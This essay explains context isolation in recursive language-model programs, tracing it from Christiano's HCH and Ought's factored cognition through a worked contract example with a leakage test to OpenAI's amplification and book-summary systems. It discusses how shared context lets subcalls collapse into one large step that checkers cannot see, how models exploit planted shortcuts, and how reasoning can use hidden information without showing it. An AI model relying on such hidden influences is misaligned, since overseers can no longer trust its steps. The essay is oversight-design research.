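# Context isolation of subcalls in recursive language-model programs

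## HCH and the reason each copy sees only its own question

A language model is a program that continues a piece of text. Its context is the text it can read while writing an answer. A recursive language-model program has the model split a question into subquestions, runs the model again on each one, and then has it combine the answers. These extra runs are called subcalls. Designers of such programs have to decide how much a subcall can read. Some give it only a single narrow prompt, which is called context isolation. Others start it with everything the calling step has already read, and many systems fall in between.

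The argument for isolating subcalls is older than recursive language-model programs. It comes from a thought experiment in AI alignment about a man who can consult copies of himself. AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems do what the people running them want.

### Hugh and his copies

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, published the thought experiment on 29 January 2016 and later reposted it on the forum LessWrong as *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018). In it, Hugh has a machine that answers each question exactly as he would if he could use the machine himself. Asking the machine therefore amounts to asking a copy of Hugh, who can ask another copy, and so on. Christiano named the process HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH", and offered it as the best way he then had to specify "a human's enlightened judgment", though he granted that it had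 plenty of problems.

The process forms a tree in which each Hugh is a node, meaning one call with its own input and its own answer. The node that receives the original question is the root. A node that asks a question is a parent, and the node that answers it is a child. One question travels down each branch and one answer travels back up. This follows from the definition, since the machine imitates how Hugh would answer question Q, and the copy has only Q to work from. If the root Hugh has read a long report, the copy knows only what Hugh wrote about it in the question. Likewise, the parent doesn't see which subquestions the child asked, which approaches it dropped, or how close it came to guessing, unless the child includes these in its answer.

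In the discussion under Christiano's post, a reader posting as Vaniver gave an example. Hugh wants to prove a conjecture and can't, but he would know how if he had lemmas A, B and C, so he asks for each one separately. The copy working on A finds that it needs three smaller lemmas and asks for those. One of them turns out to be easy, and its proof is returned to the copy that asked for it. Vaniver also noted that copies in different branches might prove the same lemma thousands of times, because questions and answers pass only up and down the tree and no branch can see the others.

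Another reader, Richard Kennaway, asked how the recursion stops. If the real Hugh responds to a question by handing it to the machine, so does every copy, and nobody does any work. Vaniver answered that Hugh should reply directly to questions he can handle and split only those that are too complicated for him. Christiano conceded that if the questions don't shrink in some such way, HCH has no unique definition, and someone would have to rule out the bad solutions. One commenter gave the example of a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer.

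Kennaway also complained that Hugh only gets the answer he would have reached unaided, but faster. That may be so, but the speed-up can be enormous. The commenter cousin_it proposed a tree of 10 levels in which each person thinks for one day and can ask 10 questions of the level below. Such a tree has about 1.1 billion nodes, so it puts some three million years of work into one answer, though nobody works for more than a day. Christiano guessed that a tree of this size is roughly enough to get from no calculus to general relativity, at least if its members can pass around references to long texts, and he added that most people are less optimistic. Cousin_it was not convinced, since a day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus. Most doubts about HCH concern this limit. A person learning a hard subject builds up concepts over months, and it is unclear how much of that understanding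 survives when the work is split among people who each have only a day.

A later comment by Rafael Harth describes HCH as a family of schemes with two settings, the person and the time *t* that each copy has to think. Of these, *t* matters for isolation, because with unlimited time the root Hugh could do everything himself and would not need the other copies.

### Fifteen-minute workers

Ought, a non-profit research organisation that set out to test these ideas, set *t* to 15 minutes. In Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, the basic unit is H, a human worker who has that long for a short task. Capability amplification means using many calls to H to do more than any one call could. The taxonomy compares ways to implement *f(x, n)*, a procedure that solves task *x* with at most *n* calls to H.

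The simplest is *f(x, n) = H(x)*: give the task to one worker and return what she says, which only works for tasks that fit into 15 minutes. With iteration, workers take turns on the same task. For three calls,

*f(x, 3) = H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init")))*,

which reads from the inside out. One worker starts from a blank answer with two calls remaining and passes her partial answer to a successor, who does the same. Everyone sees the whole task, and progress depends on notes that a worker can write and her successor can read in the time available. With recursion, *f(x, n) = H(x, H_limit n)*, so that a worker can hand subtasks to other workers, who can do likewise, until the whole tree has used up its *n* calls. If *n* has no limit, recursion is HCH.

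Ought illustrates recursion with the question "What is 351 × 5019?" The worker at the root has a workspace for the question, her subquestions and their answers, and her reply. She might ask for 300 × 5019 and 51 × 5019, get back 1,505,700 and 255,969, and add them to reach 1,761,669. The worker who handles 300 × 5019 has a workspace laid out the same way, but it starts with only that question. She doesn't see the number 351 and doesn't need it.

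The fifteen-minute limit also caps how much a worker can read. At 250 words a minute she gets through fewer than 4,000 words, with no time left to think, so she can't take in a book or the full history of a problem. Ought handles large inputs with pointers, which are labels that stand for pieces of text. A worker can open a pointer to read the text or pass the pointer on unopened. Someone summarising a book sees the first few sentences and a pointer to the rest. The limit therefore applies only to what each node reads, and the tree as a whole can work through far more, such as a list with a million entries.

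If a worker's 15 minutes keep running while she waits for an answer, the entire tree has to finish within the root's 15 minutes, but if the clock stops, she gains extra time to think. Ought prefers to stop the clock and bring in a new worker after every subcall, one who knows only what the workspace contains. Anything the previous worker thought but did not write down is lost, so the written record holds everything that passed from one step to the next.

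Ought's *Factored Cognition*, the page that introduces the wider project, gives the example of a person who has 15 minutes at a computer and can delegate to 100 fast copies of themselves, each with 15 minutes of its own. The copies provide about 25 hours of work, or about 2,500 hours if each copy also has 100 assistants. Ought uses the term "factored cognition" for thinking that people or machines have broken up in this way into many small, mostly independent tasks.

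### The same tree as a program

Replacing the worker with a language model takes only a few lines of code. Ought's tutorial on the subject, Stuhlmüller, Reppert and Stebbing (2022), *Factored Cognition Primer*, dates from the time of GPT-3, and in one chapter, Ought's *Amplification*, the term means that agents make subcalls to copies of themselves when they answer a question. The chapter builds up to the program in Ought's *Recursive amplification*, which in outline does this:

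```
answer(question, depth):
    background = empty
    if depth > 0:
        for each subquestion the model proposes for question:
            add (subquestion, answer(subquestion, depth - 1)) to background
    return the model's reply to: background + question
```

The function `answer` calls itself, just as Hugh consults Hugh. `depth` sets the number of layers of subquestions. At depth 0 the model answers directly, at depth 1 it gets one layer of subquestions, and at depth 2 those subquestions have their own subquestions. Ought's *Asking subquestions* prompts the model for two to five subquestions at a time, so a tree of depth 2 has between 7 and 31 nodes. Each node above the bottom layer calls the model twice, once to propose subquestions and once to answer its own question with their answers as background.

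At a child node, the model can read only a fixed instruction, the child's own question, and the answers to any subquestions it has asked. It can't see the parent's question or the questions of the child's siblings, which the program runs in parallel. A child whose context holds only the prompt its parent wrote plus any fixed instructions is an isolated subcall. Here the isolation takes no special effort, because the function has no argument for passing in the parent's context.

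In HCH, Hugh's copies have limited time, which restricts both what each copy reads and how much work it does. The program restricts only what each call reads. A capable model at the bottom of the tree may answer in one call a question that would take a person a week, and at depth 0 a single call does everything. Isolation helps keep each call's work small, but the parent also has to ask small questions.

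### What the small node is for

The tree is an expensive way to answer a question, and its advocates want three things in return.

HCH is meant to answer hard questions through small steps. Ought treats whether this can work as an open problem and asks which tasks, if any, would stay out of reach no matter how often the amplification was repeated. One encouraging formal result is that recursion with pointers is computationally universal, meaning that the tree can carry out any computation. The taxonomy sketches an argument in which each worker performs a single step of a Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and rewrites a tape one cell at a time, so she needs to see only the current cell. This shows that the workers could follow any procedure they were given, but not that 15-minute workers who don't know the subject could come up with the procedure, which is the hard part.

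The *Factored Cognition* page in Ought's primer contrasts outcome-based systems, where people supervise only the final result, with process-based systems, where people break a task down in ways they understand and supervise the reasoning steps directly. Supervising steps takes less work when each subcall is isolated. If a node's input is one short question plus a few answers, a checker can read everything the node was given and judge its reply without knowing what the tree is for. For example, anyone can confirm that 300 × 5019 is 1,505,700 without knowing why the product was needed.

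Local checks can still miss failures. Ought warns that a large tree may fail even though no worker does anything that looks like a mistake to her. Suppose two children each supply a distance, one in miles and the other in kilometres, and neither states the unit. Both numbers are right and the parent adds them correctly, but the total is wrong. Ordinary errors also accumulate with size. If each step independently has a 1% chance of error, a tree of 100 steps contains at least one error about 63% of the time, and a mistake at the root spoils the answer regardless of what happened below. So even a tree that people can check needs a good deal of checking, by people or by other nodes.

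The last aim is to collect training data. Teaching a machine-learning system to deliberate requires examples of deliberation, and the only concrete way Ought knew to get them was to record people taking explicit actions in narrow contexts. Each record pairs what a person saw with what she did. A learner can imitate that, and applying the learned behaviour repeatedly yields a tree of machine-made steps, each of which a person could have made in the time allowed. The narrow context matters because the record must include everything the worker relied on. If she drew on something she read an hour earlier and the record leaves it out, the learner gets the wrong input for the action it copies. Pointers also help, because when a worker acts without opening one, Ought can reuse her action for every text that might have been behind it.

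Christiano made this aim exact by defining HCHᴾ, for a prediction algorithm P, as P's prediction of what a human would say after consulting HCHᴾ. P only has to predict one person's next answer. Such a predictor is easier to build than one that predicts what the whole tree would say, though he expected its predictions to be worse. The resulting system can't be more capable than P, and he suspected it would be less capable. The benefit also depends on training with the individual steps, because training only on root questions and final answers doesn't push a learner to reproduce the small steps in between. OpenAI and others who later trained similar systems had to decide how much of the tree to keep.

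All three aims depend on the claim that the final answer came from many steps, each small enough for a person with little time to perform or check.

Even the founding texts contain reasons to relax isolation. Vaniver suggested that Hugh might pass his copies the whole chain of questions so far, in case the questions became circular. Ought considered letting a worker inspect the workspaces above hers, for instance to learn which unit would be most useful to her parent, and the first exercise in Ought's *Recursive amplification* is to give the model the questions from higher up. However, *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* reports that a new context for each subquestion gives a model less opportunity to use information from the original question without showing this in its reasoning. Such hidden use would weaken the bounded-node claim.

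## One question run under four context rules

The easiest way to see the effect of isolation is to run one question through the same tree several times, changing only what the children can read. In this example, which uses invented numbers, a hospital has a 200,000-token contract with a software supplier. A token is the unit of text a language model reads, and 200,000 tokens is about 150,000 English words. The hospital asks, "May we end this contract in its third year without paying a fee?"

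Three passages together show that the answer is no. Clause 14 lets the hospital leave after 24 months. Clause 92, much further on, charges a fee to any customer who accepted the "launch terms". Clause 2 defines the launch terms as an opening discount and records that the hospital took it.

An ordinary program cuts the contract into 40 excerpts of 5,000 tokens and gives each one to a separate child. The root question takes up 50 tokens, each subquestion 100 and each child's answer 200. The root reads the 40 answers and replies. The token counts leave out fixed instructions and include each node's context once, at its largest.

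### The four runs

In the isolated run, each child reads its excerpt and the subquestion "List every clause in this excerpt that affects either party's right to end the contract, with any condition or fee", a total of 5,100 tokens. The children read 204,000 tokens altogether and the root reads 8,050, which makes 212,050 for the run. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes a real system with a similar rule, in which each subagent receives its assigned entry, relevant excerpts and output format instructions, and shares no memory or channel with its siblings.

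Checking one child means reading its prompt and answer, 5,300 tokens in total, which takes about 16 minutes at the 250 words a minute that Ought assumes. The root is harder to check because it has the largest context in the tree, and cutting the contract into more pieces makes that context larger. With 80 children, the excerpts shrink to 2,500 tokens, but the root reads 16,050. The two sizes balance at about 32 children, where no node reads more than 6,450 tokens. Lowering that maximum takes another layer. If five extra nodes each merge eight of the 40 answers, the root's context drops to 1,050 tokens and the children's 5,100 becomes the maximum. Layers also add overhead, since *Spine* (2026), a paper on coding agents, points out that finer splitting through child agents means more agent runs and more messages.

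The isolated run can also miss the answer. The child given clause 2 receives a definition and nothing about ending the contract, so it returns "none". The child given clause 92 reports a fee for customers on the launch terms. The results don't include whether the hospital is such a customer, so the root has to guess unless it detects the gap and runs a second round of 40 calls, which brings the total to 424,050 tokens. Losses of this kind are common when one model condenses text for another. In *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (He, Narayan and colleagues, 2025), small models summarised long documents for larger models that did not receive the originals. Of the errors in the summaries, 36.3% were wrong answers, 33.3% missing answers and 30.4% missing details.

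The prefixed run puts the root question in front of each child's prompt. This adds 50 tokens per child and leaves the largest context unchanged. A child whose prompt includes the hospital's concern about a fee may also mention the discount in clause 2. The checker has to read 50 more tokens and consider whether the child slanted its list towards the root question, for example by leaving out the supplier's rights because the hospital asked only about its own.

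In the inheriting run, the root reads the whole contract, and each child starts with a copy of the root's context followed by the same 5,100-token prompt. Repeating the excerpt is wasteful, but it keeps the prompt identical across runs. Each child reads 205,150 tokens and the total reaches 8,414,050, about 40 times that of the isolated run. A checker would need more than ten hours to read everything that might have shaped one child's answer. She could still check whether the answer is right by comparing it with the excerpt, which takes a quarter of an hour, but she wouldn't learn what produced it.

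In the fetching run, each child starts with the isolated prompt and a tool that returns any part of the contract on request. *Context Engineering 2.0* (2025) describes the same layout, in which the model's context holds short references while an outside store keeps the full data. Ought used pointers in the same way for human workers. If each child fetches one more passage of 5,000 tokens, the child with clause 92 can look up "launch terms" and report that the fee applies. The checker needs about half an hour to read the prompt, the fetched passage and the answer, and also needs a complete log of what the child opened.

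| Run | One child reads | Largest context | Total for the tree | Checker reads, per child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated | 5,100 | 8,050 | 212,050 | 5,300 |
| Prefixed with root question | 5,150 | 8,050 | 214,050 | 5,350 |
| Inheriting | 205,150 | 208,050 | 8,414,050 | 205,350 |
| Fetching, one passage each | 10,100 | 10,100 | 412,050 | 10,300 |

The total in the fetching row holds only if each child reads a small part of the contract. A child that opened the whole contract would read 200,100 tokens, and 40 such children would bring the total to about 8 million. A designer can prevent this by capping the tokens each child may read. In a similar scheme that Ought proposed for the number of calls, each workspace has a budget, a parent decides how much of it a subcall may use, and the subcall reports how much it used. The same bookkeeping would work for tokens.

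The inheriting row, however, overstates the computation required. A server can store its work on the opening of a text and reuse it for every call that begins the same way (prefix caching). All 40 inheriting children begin with the same 200,050 tokens, so the server has to process only about 412,000 tokens of new text. *Spine* notes that caching doesn't help when the same passage follows different openings. If 30 children in the fetching run each open clause 2 after their own excerpt, the server processes clause 2 thirty times. Caching doesn't change what is in a call's context, so every inheriting child still has the full contract in view.

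### A test for leakage

Let *q* be the prompt that the parent writes for a child, here the subquestion and the excerpt. Let *c* be everything else the parent has: the root question, the rest of the contract and anything it has concluded so far. Let *a* be the child's answer. An isolated child's answer depends only on *q*, while an inheriting child's answer depends on both *c* and *q*. Context leakage is any influence of *c* on *a* that doesn't pass through *q*.

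A tester can check for isolation by holding *q* fixed, changing a part of *c* that *q* doesn't mention, and seeing whether the answer changes. For example, *q* could be a narrower subquestion, "Does clause 14 allow the hospital to leave in its third year without a fee? Answer yes or no", together with the excerpt that contains clause 14. The tester then prepares two contracts that are identical within the excerpt but differ in clause 92, which imposes the fee in one and deals with parking in the other. Because a model's output is partly random, the tester has to ask the child the question many times under each contract and compare how often it answers yes.

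Suppose the isolated child answers yes 90% of the time under both contracts. The rate must be the same for both because the child receives identical input. If the inheriting child answers yes 90% of the time when clause 92 is about parking but 10% of the time when it imposes the fee, then something outside the prompt has changed the answer.

Conditional mutual information puts a number on the change. In words, it is the average amount by which learning *c* reduces uncertainty about *a* for someone who already knows *q*. In symbols,

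*I(a; c | q) = H(a | q) − H(a | c, q)*,

where *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For a single fixed prompt this equals

*Σ p(c | q) Σ p(a | c, q) log₂ [ p(a | c, q) / p(a | q) ]*,

with the outer sum over contexts and the inner sum over answers. If the two contracts are equally likely, someone who knows only the prompt sees the inheriting child answer yes half the time, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Someone who also knows the contract has 0.47 bits left. The leakage is the difference, 0.53 bits. For the isolated child it is zero.

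*Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2024) uses this quantity to study how prompts sway models and calls it the susceptibility of a question. It is zero when the context has no effect and can't exceed the entropy of the answer. The paper estimates it by sampling, using 600 contexts for each type of question. As in an inheriting subcall, the input is the context followed by the query, which *Efficiently Computing Susceptibility to Context in Language Models* (2024) writes as *c ⊕ q*.

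Their results also help decide which part of *c* to change. Du and colleagues tested six Pythia models, which are open and, at 70 million to 12 billion parameters, small by current standards. Contexts that named the subject of a question shifted the answer significantly more than contexts that didn't, for 95–100% of open questions and 83–100% of yes/no questions, depending on the model. So a tester who edits the supplier's postal address and sees no change in the answer has learned very little. The useful edits are to passages that are relevant to the root question and lie outside the excerpt.

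The tester also has to make the edits herself instead of computing the formula from saved runs. In ordinary use, the parent writes *q* after reading *c*, so a detailed prompt may fit only one contract. The context then never varies for that prompt, and the formula returns zero even if the child relies heavily on the contract.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) give a stricter, yes-or-no form of the test in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*. They call a rule invariant if its output depends only on the visible part of the text. A model that reads only its own subproblem is invariant by construction, while one that reads everything may or may not be.

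The other two runs fall in between. In the prefixed run, the root question is the only part of *c* that can leak, so replacing it might change the answer, but editing clause 92 will not. In the fetching run, clause 92 can affect the answer only if the child has opened it. If *f* stands for the passages the child fetched, then *I(a; c | q, f)* is zero. Outside material still reaches the child, but a log records what it fetched.

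None of this means that an isolated child knows nothing about *c*. The parent wrote *q* after seeing some of *c*, so *q* carries information about it, with a ceiling set by its length. For an isolated child,

*I(a; c) ≤ I(q; c) ≤ L log₂ V*,

where *L* is the number of tokens in the prompt and *V* the number of different tokens the model can use. If *V* is 100,000, a subquestion of 100 tokens can carry at most about 1,660 bits. Ordinary English carries far less, but there is still plenty of room for the parent's own opinion. "Confirm that clause 14 lets the hospital leave freely" gives away the expected answer, and the leakage test doesn't register it, because the hint is inside *q*.

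Christiano has considered much tighter limits because he was concerned that some inputs might corrupt the person who reads them. He speculated that limiting each node to 10⁸ possible inputs, roughly 10 words of typical English, would probably be safe, and that allowing 10³⁰, roughly 38 words, would probably be unsafe. By that standard, even the bare 100-token subquestion, at about 75 words, is too long, and the excerpt is far too long.

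A token cap also limits information less as models improve. He et al. estimated how much information a summary holds about its source by comparing the summary's probability given that source with its average probability across all the sources. A model with 7 billion parameters conveyed 5.5 times as many bits per token as a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same family. A stronger parent can presumably also fit more of what it has read into a subquestion of the same length.

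### Where outside material gets in

Copying the parent's whole context is the most obvious way to pass information to a subcall, but a subcall that starts fresh can still receive information in other ways. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a fresh subagent doesn't receive the parent's conversation but, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), does receive the project's standing instruction files, a snapshot of the state of the code and any preloaded skills. The handbook warns that "Fresh is not the same as independent." If the parent has written a conclusion into one of those instruction files, a child that starts later may read it.

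Context can also reach a subcall through memory. *EffGen* (2026), a framework for building agents from small language models, has separate settings for whether a subagent inherits its parent's tools and whether it inherits its parent's memory. With the memory setting on, parent and child use the same store, so the child can read anything the parent has saved there, even if the child's prompt doesn't mention it. Similarly, if each child writes its answer to a file in a shared folder and has a tool for opening files, later children can read what earlier ones wrote.

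Programming languages can limit such sharing through function scope. In *LACUNA* (2026), a Scala program can call an agent as it would call a function. If a designer wraps that call in a function that takes only a prompt, the subagent sees the prompt and any top-level definitions, but none of the caller's local variables. The designer can see what the subagent will get by looking at the function's inputs. Top-level definitions could still leak information, though the leak would be small and visible.

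### Why a right answer stops being evidence

Suppose the inheriting run correctly answers no. Its record looks like that of the isolated run, with 40 narrow subquestions, 40 short answers and a conclusion. But every child held the whole contract and the root question, so any of them could have worked out the answer to the root question and put it in its reply, even the child whose excerpt covered only delivery dates. The root had also read the contract and could have worked out the answer itself. A record that looks like many small steps may therefore come from one large step. The collapse argument is that when a child holds everything, a correct answer is no longer evidence that small steps are enough.

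These made-up probabilities illustrate how much evidence is lost. If small steps are enough for questions like this one, either run is right 95% of the time. If they aren't enough, the isolated run can only guess and is right 50% of the time, while the inheriting run is right 90% of the time because its model has read the whole contract. One correct answer then multiplies the odds that small steps are enough by 1.9 if it comes from the isolated run, and by about 1.06 if it comes from the inheriting run. After ten independent questions, all answered correctly, the factors are about 600 and 1.7.

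Yang and colleagues show the collapse in small trained models. They generated arithmetic expressions, such as add(square(double(2)), 1) with results modulo 10, and trained two copies of the same six-layer network on the same calculations. One copy read the whole written trace of each calculation, while the other read only the subproblem it was working on at each step. The training data contained a planted shortcut. In one version, a value deep inside the calculation always matched the final answer during training and stayed visible in the full trace. When they broke that link at test time, the full-trace model got 7.0% of answers right and gave the planted value 92.7% of the time, while the isolated model got 87.3% right. Across six kinds of shortcut, the full-trace model scored between 0.3% and 14.7%, and the isolated model between 86.0% and 99.7%.

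Before the link was broken, the full-trace model scored at least 99.7% on new examples in every version, so its ordinary test results did not show that it was copying.

The paper also proves that this must happen when the shortest rule that fits the training data by reading everything is shorter than any rule that fits it by reading the subproblem alone. In that case, the full-context rule isn't invariant, and there is at least one training subproblem that it answers correctly in its surroundings and differently on its own. If the rule instead gave the same answers on the bare subproblems, it would also fit the data by reading the subproblem alone, which contradicts the assumption that every such rule is longer.

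The results apply to tiny networks trained from scratch on toy arithmetic, and a large model given a fork and a clear instruction may well keep to its subquestion. The same paper proves that a model reading the full trace can imitate the isolated one with little overhead, so leakage allows collapse but doesn't guarantee it. Someone looking only at the final answers can't tell whether the model collapsed.

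*LCM* (2026), a system for managing the context of coding agents, requires a subagent that delegates to state which slice of the work it is handing over and which part it is keeping. If it would keep nothing, the system rejects the call and tells the subagent to do the work itself. This prevents a question from being passed down the tree unchanged, the problem that Kennaway raised about HCH. The rule can't detect a child that accepts a narrow slice and answers the root question anyway, because it compares only descriptions of work, not what the child does with its context.

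Isolation alone doesn't prevent collapse. A parent could paste all 200,000 tokens into the child's prompt. The leakage would be zero, because *c* would add nothing beyond the prompt, yet the child could still answer the root question in a single call. Testing the bounded-node claim therefore requires measuring both the leakage and how much the largest node reads.

How much collapse matters depends on why the nodes are small. It matters most when the goal is to answer hard questions through small steps, because the tree must then succeed where no single node could. The safety case also depends on each node being weaker than the whole tree. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, a debate with the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, Christiano describes his aim as building weaker agents that do no problematic optimisation internally, and combining them in a way that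 adds capability without adding such optimisation. If each node can do the whole job, the nodes are no weaker than the tree, and every node has whatever made a single powerful model worrying.

Supervision of the steps suffers less. The checker can still compare each answer with its excerpt and catch a clause that doesn't exist. But she can't assume the answer came from the excerpt, and the cause of a wrong answer may be anywhere in 205,150 tokens. When Anthropic's researchers compared shared and separate contexts in 2023, they worried about the same problem, that an answer could depend on the original question without showing it.

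The harm to training data depends on what is saved. If someone saves the child's 5,100-token prompt and its answer but leaves out the inherited context, the learner in the clause 14 example would see the same prompt answered yes half the time and no half the time, and could do no better than assign each answer a probability of one half. If a model's loss is the average number of bits of surprise at each answer, the lowest loss it can reach from *q* alone is higher than the lowest it can reach from *c* and *q* by exactly the measure of leakage, *I(a; c | q)*, which is 0.53 bits here. Saving the whole inherited context fixes this, but a model trained on that data then learns to act on 200,000 tokens, which is no longer a small step that a person could have taken in the time allowed.

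### What defenders of shared context can say

HCH lets a parent write any prompt, so Hugh could copy the entire contract into his question. But HCH also limits each copy's time *t*, and a person needs ten hours to read the contract. If *t* is 15 minutes, a copy can read only the first 2.5%. If *t* is a day, as in cousin_it's tree, a copy could read nearly all of it but would have little time left to think. A model reads all 200,000 tokens in one call, so a fork gives it context that a person in HCH wouldn't have time to use. The argument that a fork is only a quick way of doing what HCH already allows therefore works only for someone who defends a large *t* and accepts that a "small" step can be a day's work. Strong HCH is a variant that lets copies exchange follow-up messages but keeps the time limit.

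A context can leak information from a parent call and still be short. The prefixed run leaks, but its largest node reads no more than in the isolated run. Passing down every ancestor's question would add about 1,000 tokens to the context of a child at the bottom of a ten-level tree, if each question has 100 tokens. That is acceptable if the only concern is the size of each step, and it may save a second round of calls. It is less suitable if the answers should be independent. Fifty tokens are enough to tell 40 children the question the root is meant to answer, and a model can often use general knowledge to guess the answer to a yes/no question about a standard kind of contract. If many children lean towards the usual answer, the root may treat their agreement as 40 separate findings.

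Copies also share knowledge whatever their prompts contain. Every Hugh remembers Hugh's life, and every call to a model uses the same weights, the numbers set by training. A child may not have this contract in its prompt, but the model may have been trained on thousands like it. Editing clause 92 doesn't change that knowledge, so the knowledge doesn't count as leakage or affect the test. It matters for the collapse argument only when the answer to the root question is already in the weights. If the contract had been public before the model's training, even an isolated child might recall the fee, and its success would be weak evidence about small steps. A tester can avoid this by using a new contract or changing the facts in an old one. The test does detect a shared memory store, because the store's contents depend on the task.

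The most interesting objection to narrow prompts is that a child given one can't judge what its work is for. A child asked to list termination clauses can't tell whether the list will help a hospital plan its budget or help someone cheat a supplier, so it can't warn anyone. On this view, some leakage makes the program safer, because a child that sees the root question can object to it.

Discussions of HCH have described the person at each node in different ways, which lead to different answers. In one version, the person is Bob, hired through an online marketplace for small jobs, who reads a question, thinks briefly and replies. The safety of the tree then depends on his good intentions and on other people being able to read what he writes. In a second version, a team of safety researchers writes down 100 million possible questions in advance, with the subquestions each should lead to and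 simple code for combining the answers, and the "person" is a lookup in that table. In a third, the team writes a manual, Bob studies it, and researchers monitor how he applies it. Bob is then a compressed version of the table, as a trained translator is a compressed version of an impossibly long list of English sentences and their German translations.

The argument built on these pictures is that Bob alone gives too weak a reason to trust the tree. Any understanding of the purpose has to come from the team that designed the table or the manual, because the team can study how the whole tree behaves. A manual is useful as a context rule because it is the same for every contract and is written without this hospital in mind, so it leaks nothing about the case. In the worked example, it could include the line "Also report every definition of a term that other clauses might use." The child that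 holds clause 2 would then report the launch terms without being given the question about the fee. A manual of 2,000 tokens would raise each child's context to 7,100 tokens and add 80,000 tokens to the total, far fewer than inheritance would add.

Critics of this view answer that it gives up part of HCH's appeal, which was that ordinary human judgement, applied at every step, might handle problems no researcher had foreseen. If Bob only follows the manual, whoever writes it has to foresee those problems. Defenders concede some of this, but point out that a person with a manual can still do things a table can't, such as understand a question with a typing error in it.

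The manual and Bob's judgement don't help with a danger that appears only when two excerpts are read together. Suppose clause 131 lets the supplier delete all patient records on the day the contract ends. The child that holds clause 14 and the child that holds clause 131 can each give a correct answer that looks harmless. In the isolated run only the root sees both, so its instructions have to tell it to look for such combinations, and a checker's time is best spent on its 8,050 tokens.

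## Two early trained systems and what their nodes could read

OpenAI built two early systems that Christiano worked on. The 2018 system used small steps to produce training examples, but the finished model answered on its own, without a tree of calls. The 2021 system kept its tree after training and made more than two hundred short calls for every book it summarised.

### Amplification on toy problems

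*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes iterated amplification, a method for training models on tasks that nobody can perform or judge directly, such as designing a transit system. The human expert, H, only has to split a question into parts and combine the answers. A model, X, answers the parts.

H receives a question Q and writes a subquestion, which the current version of the model X answers. She reads the answer and writes another subquestion, and after a fixed number of subquestions she answers Q. X then trains on Q and H's answer, so it learns to do in one step what H and several copies of X did together. At the start X answers at random, so H can answer only the questions she needs no help with. X learns those answers, which lets H answer slightly harder questions, and the process repeats. To save H's time, another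 model, H′, learns from recorded transcripts to predict her subquestions and final answers, and it generates X's training examples in her place.

One of the five test tasks uses a rule σ that shuffles 64 items. To find where item *x* ends up after 13 shuffles, H asks X where *x* ends up after six and gets *y*. She then asks where *y* ends up after six more and gets *z*. Finally, she looks up where one further shuffle sends *z*. This look-up is a "primitive question", whose answer comes straight from the data and is always correct, whereas X's two answers may be wrong. The other four tasks are to evaluate a variable in a chain of definitions, to add up a function over all inputs that match a pattern, to find the distance between two points in a network, and to find the label of the part of a network that contains a given point.

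A hand-written program, not a person, played H in all five tasks. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) explains that a real human would have introduced complications. X learned every task almost as quickly as a model trained directly on correct answers. Direct training needed tens of millions of correct examples, while amplification needed 6,000 to 24,000 calls to H, depending on the task, and about twice as much computation per question.

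### A small decomposer and a model that reads everything

X has an encoder that reads the whole problem, which in these tasks is a list of 8 to 128 facts of a few tokens each, and a decoder that answers questions about it. X encodes each problem once and reuses the encoding for every subquestion, which made training about ten times faster. The decoder handles questions in batches, and Christiano and colleagues left out the component that would have let questions in a batch influence one another. H and H′ work only from questions, answers and the individual facts they look up, so neither has access to the whole problem.

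A child in this system therefore reads more of the problem than its parent does. It would still pass the leakage test, because X never receives the root question. But nothing limits how much X does in one step. When asked where an item ends up after 31 shuffles, X can see the full table of σ and answers immediately, without recording how it reached the answer.

When only the decomposer is bounded, a person can check the split and the combination. In the example, she can confirm that six, six and one make 13, and that σ sends *z* where H said. She can't confirm *y* or *z* without splitting those questions too, and then the questions below them. OpenAI describes the effort of assembling a whole solution by hand this way as exponential.

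The finished system offers even less to check, because training discards the decomposition and X answers the root question in one call. Christiano and colleagues point out that X may learn "heuristics that treat the problem holistically". They count this as an advantage, since solving an interesting problem in independent pieces can be much less efficient than considering it whole. So the bounded-node claim is false of the finished X's answers. It is partly true of X's training, because X never saw a known correct answer, and what it learned about right and wrong had to come through H's small steps. This is useful for producing a training signal, but it does little to show how X reached a particular answer.

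The shortest-path task is the oddest of the five because H asks X the same question it was given, which is to find the first step on the route from one point to another. H compares X's reply with another candidate, often a random neighbour of the starting point, and returns whichever X rates as closer. An ordinary recursive program that did this would never finish, which is the problem Kennaway raised about HCH. The method works in training because each round starts from the X that earlier rounds produced, and a slightly better guess is enough to make progress. In this task, at least, X learned something from the small steps that a tree of the same steps could not have computed.

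The experiment also didn't test the hardest case, a problem too big for one reader. Its largest problems were about 1,000 tokens long, which a person could read in a few minutes. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that using a hand-written H gives no evidence about whether people can split up real tasks.

### A tree of book summaries

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) describes a version of GPT-3 trained to summarise novels. A fixed program cuts a book into about 200 passages of roughly 600 tokens, and the model summarises each passage in at most 128 tokens. It then summarises these summaries in groups of 10 to 13, joined end to end, and repeats the process until one summary remains, usually three levels above the passages. The same model does every step. It trained first on summaries written by hired labelers, then by reinforcement learning,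 which adjusted it towards outputs that scored well on a measure learned from the labelers' comparisons. Each step was rewarded separately, so the reward for a passage summary did not depend on how useful it was at higher levels.

GPT-3 could read at most 2,048 tokens at once, or about 1,500 words. At the pace Ought assumed, a person reads that in six minutes, so every node fits easily within Ought's fifteen minutes. Labelers took about two and a half minutes to read a passage and four more to write its summary, while reading a whole book took them more than 12 hours on average. Wu and colleagues also say the tree helps with supervision, because a person with access to it can often trace a fact in the final summary to the passage it came from.

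The nodes are small but not independent. The program puts earlier summaries from the same level in front of each new passage, as many as fit, because a passage from the middle of a novel makes little sense to a reader who hasn't met the characters. Wu and colleagues also wanted each summary to follow on from the one before, since a later step might join them. In early tests, the added summaries helped the model predict what labelers would write. Adding the preceding text of the book instead made results worse, which they attributed to the model's short context.

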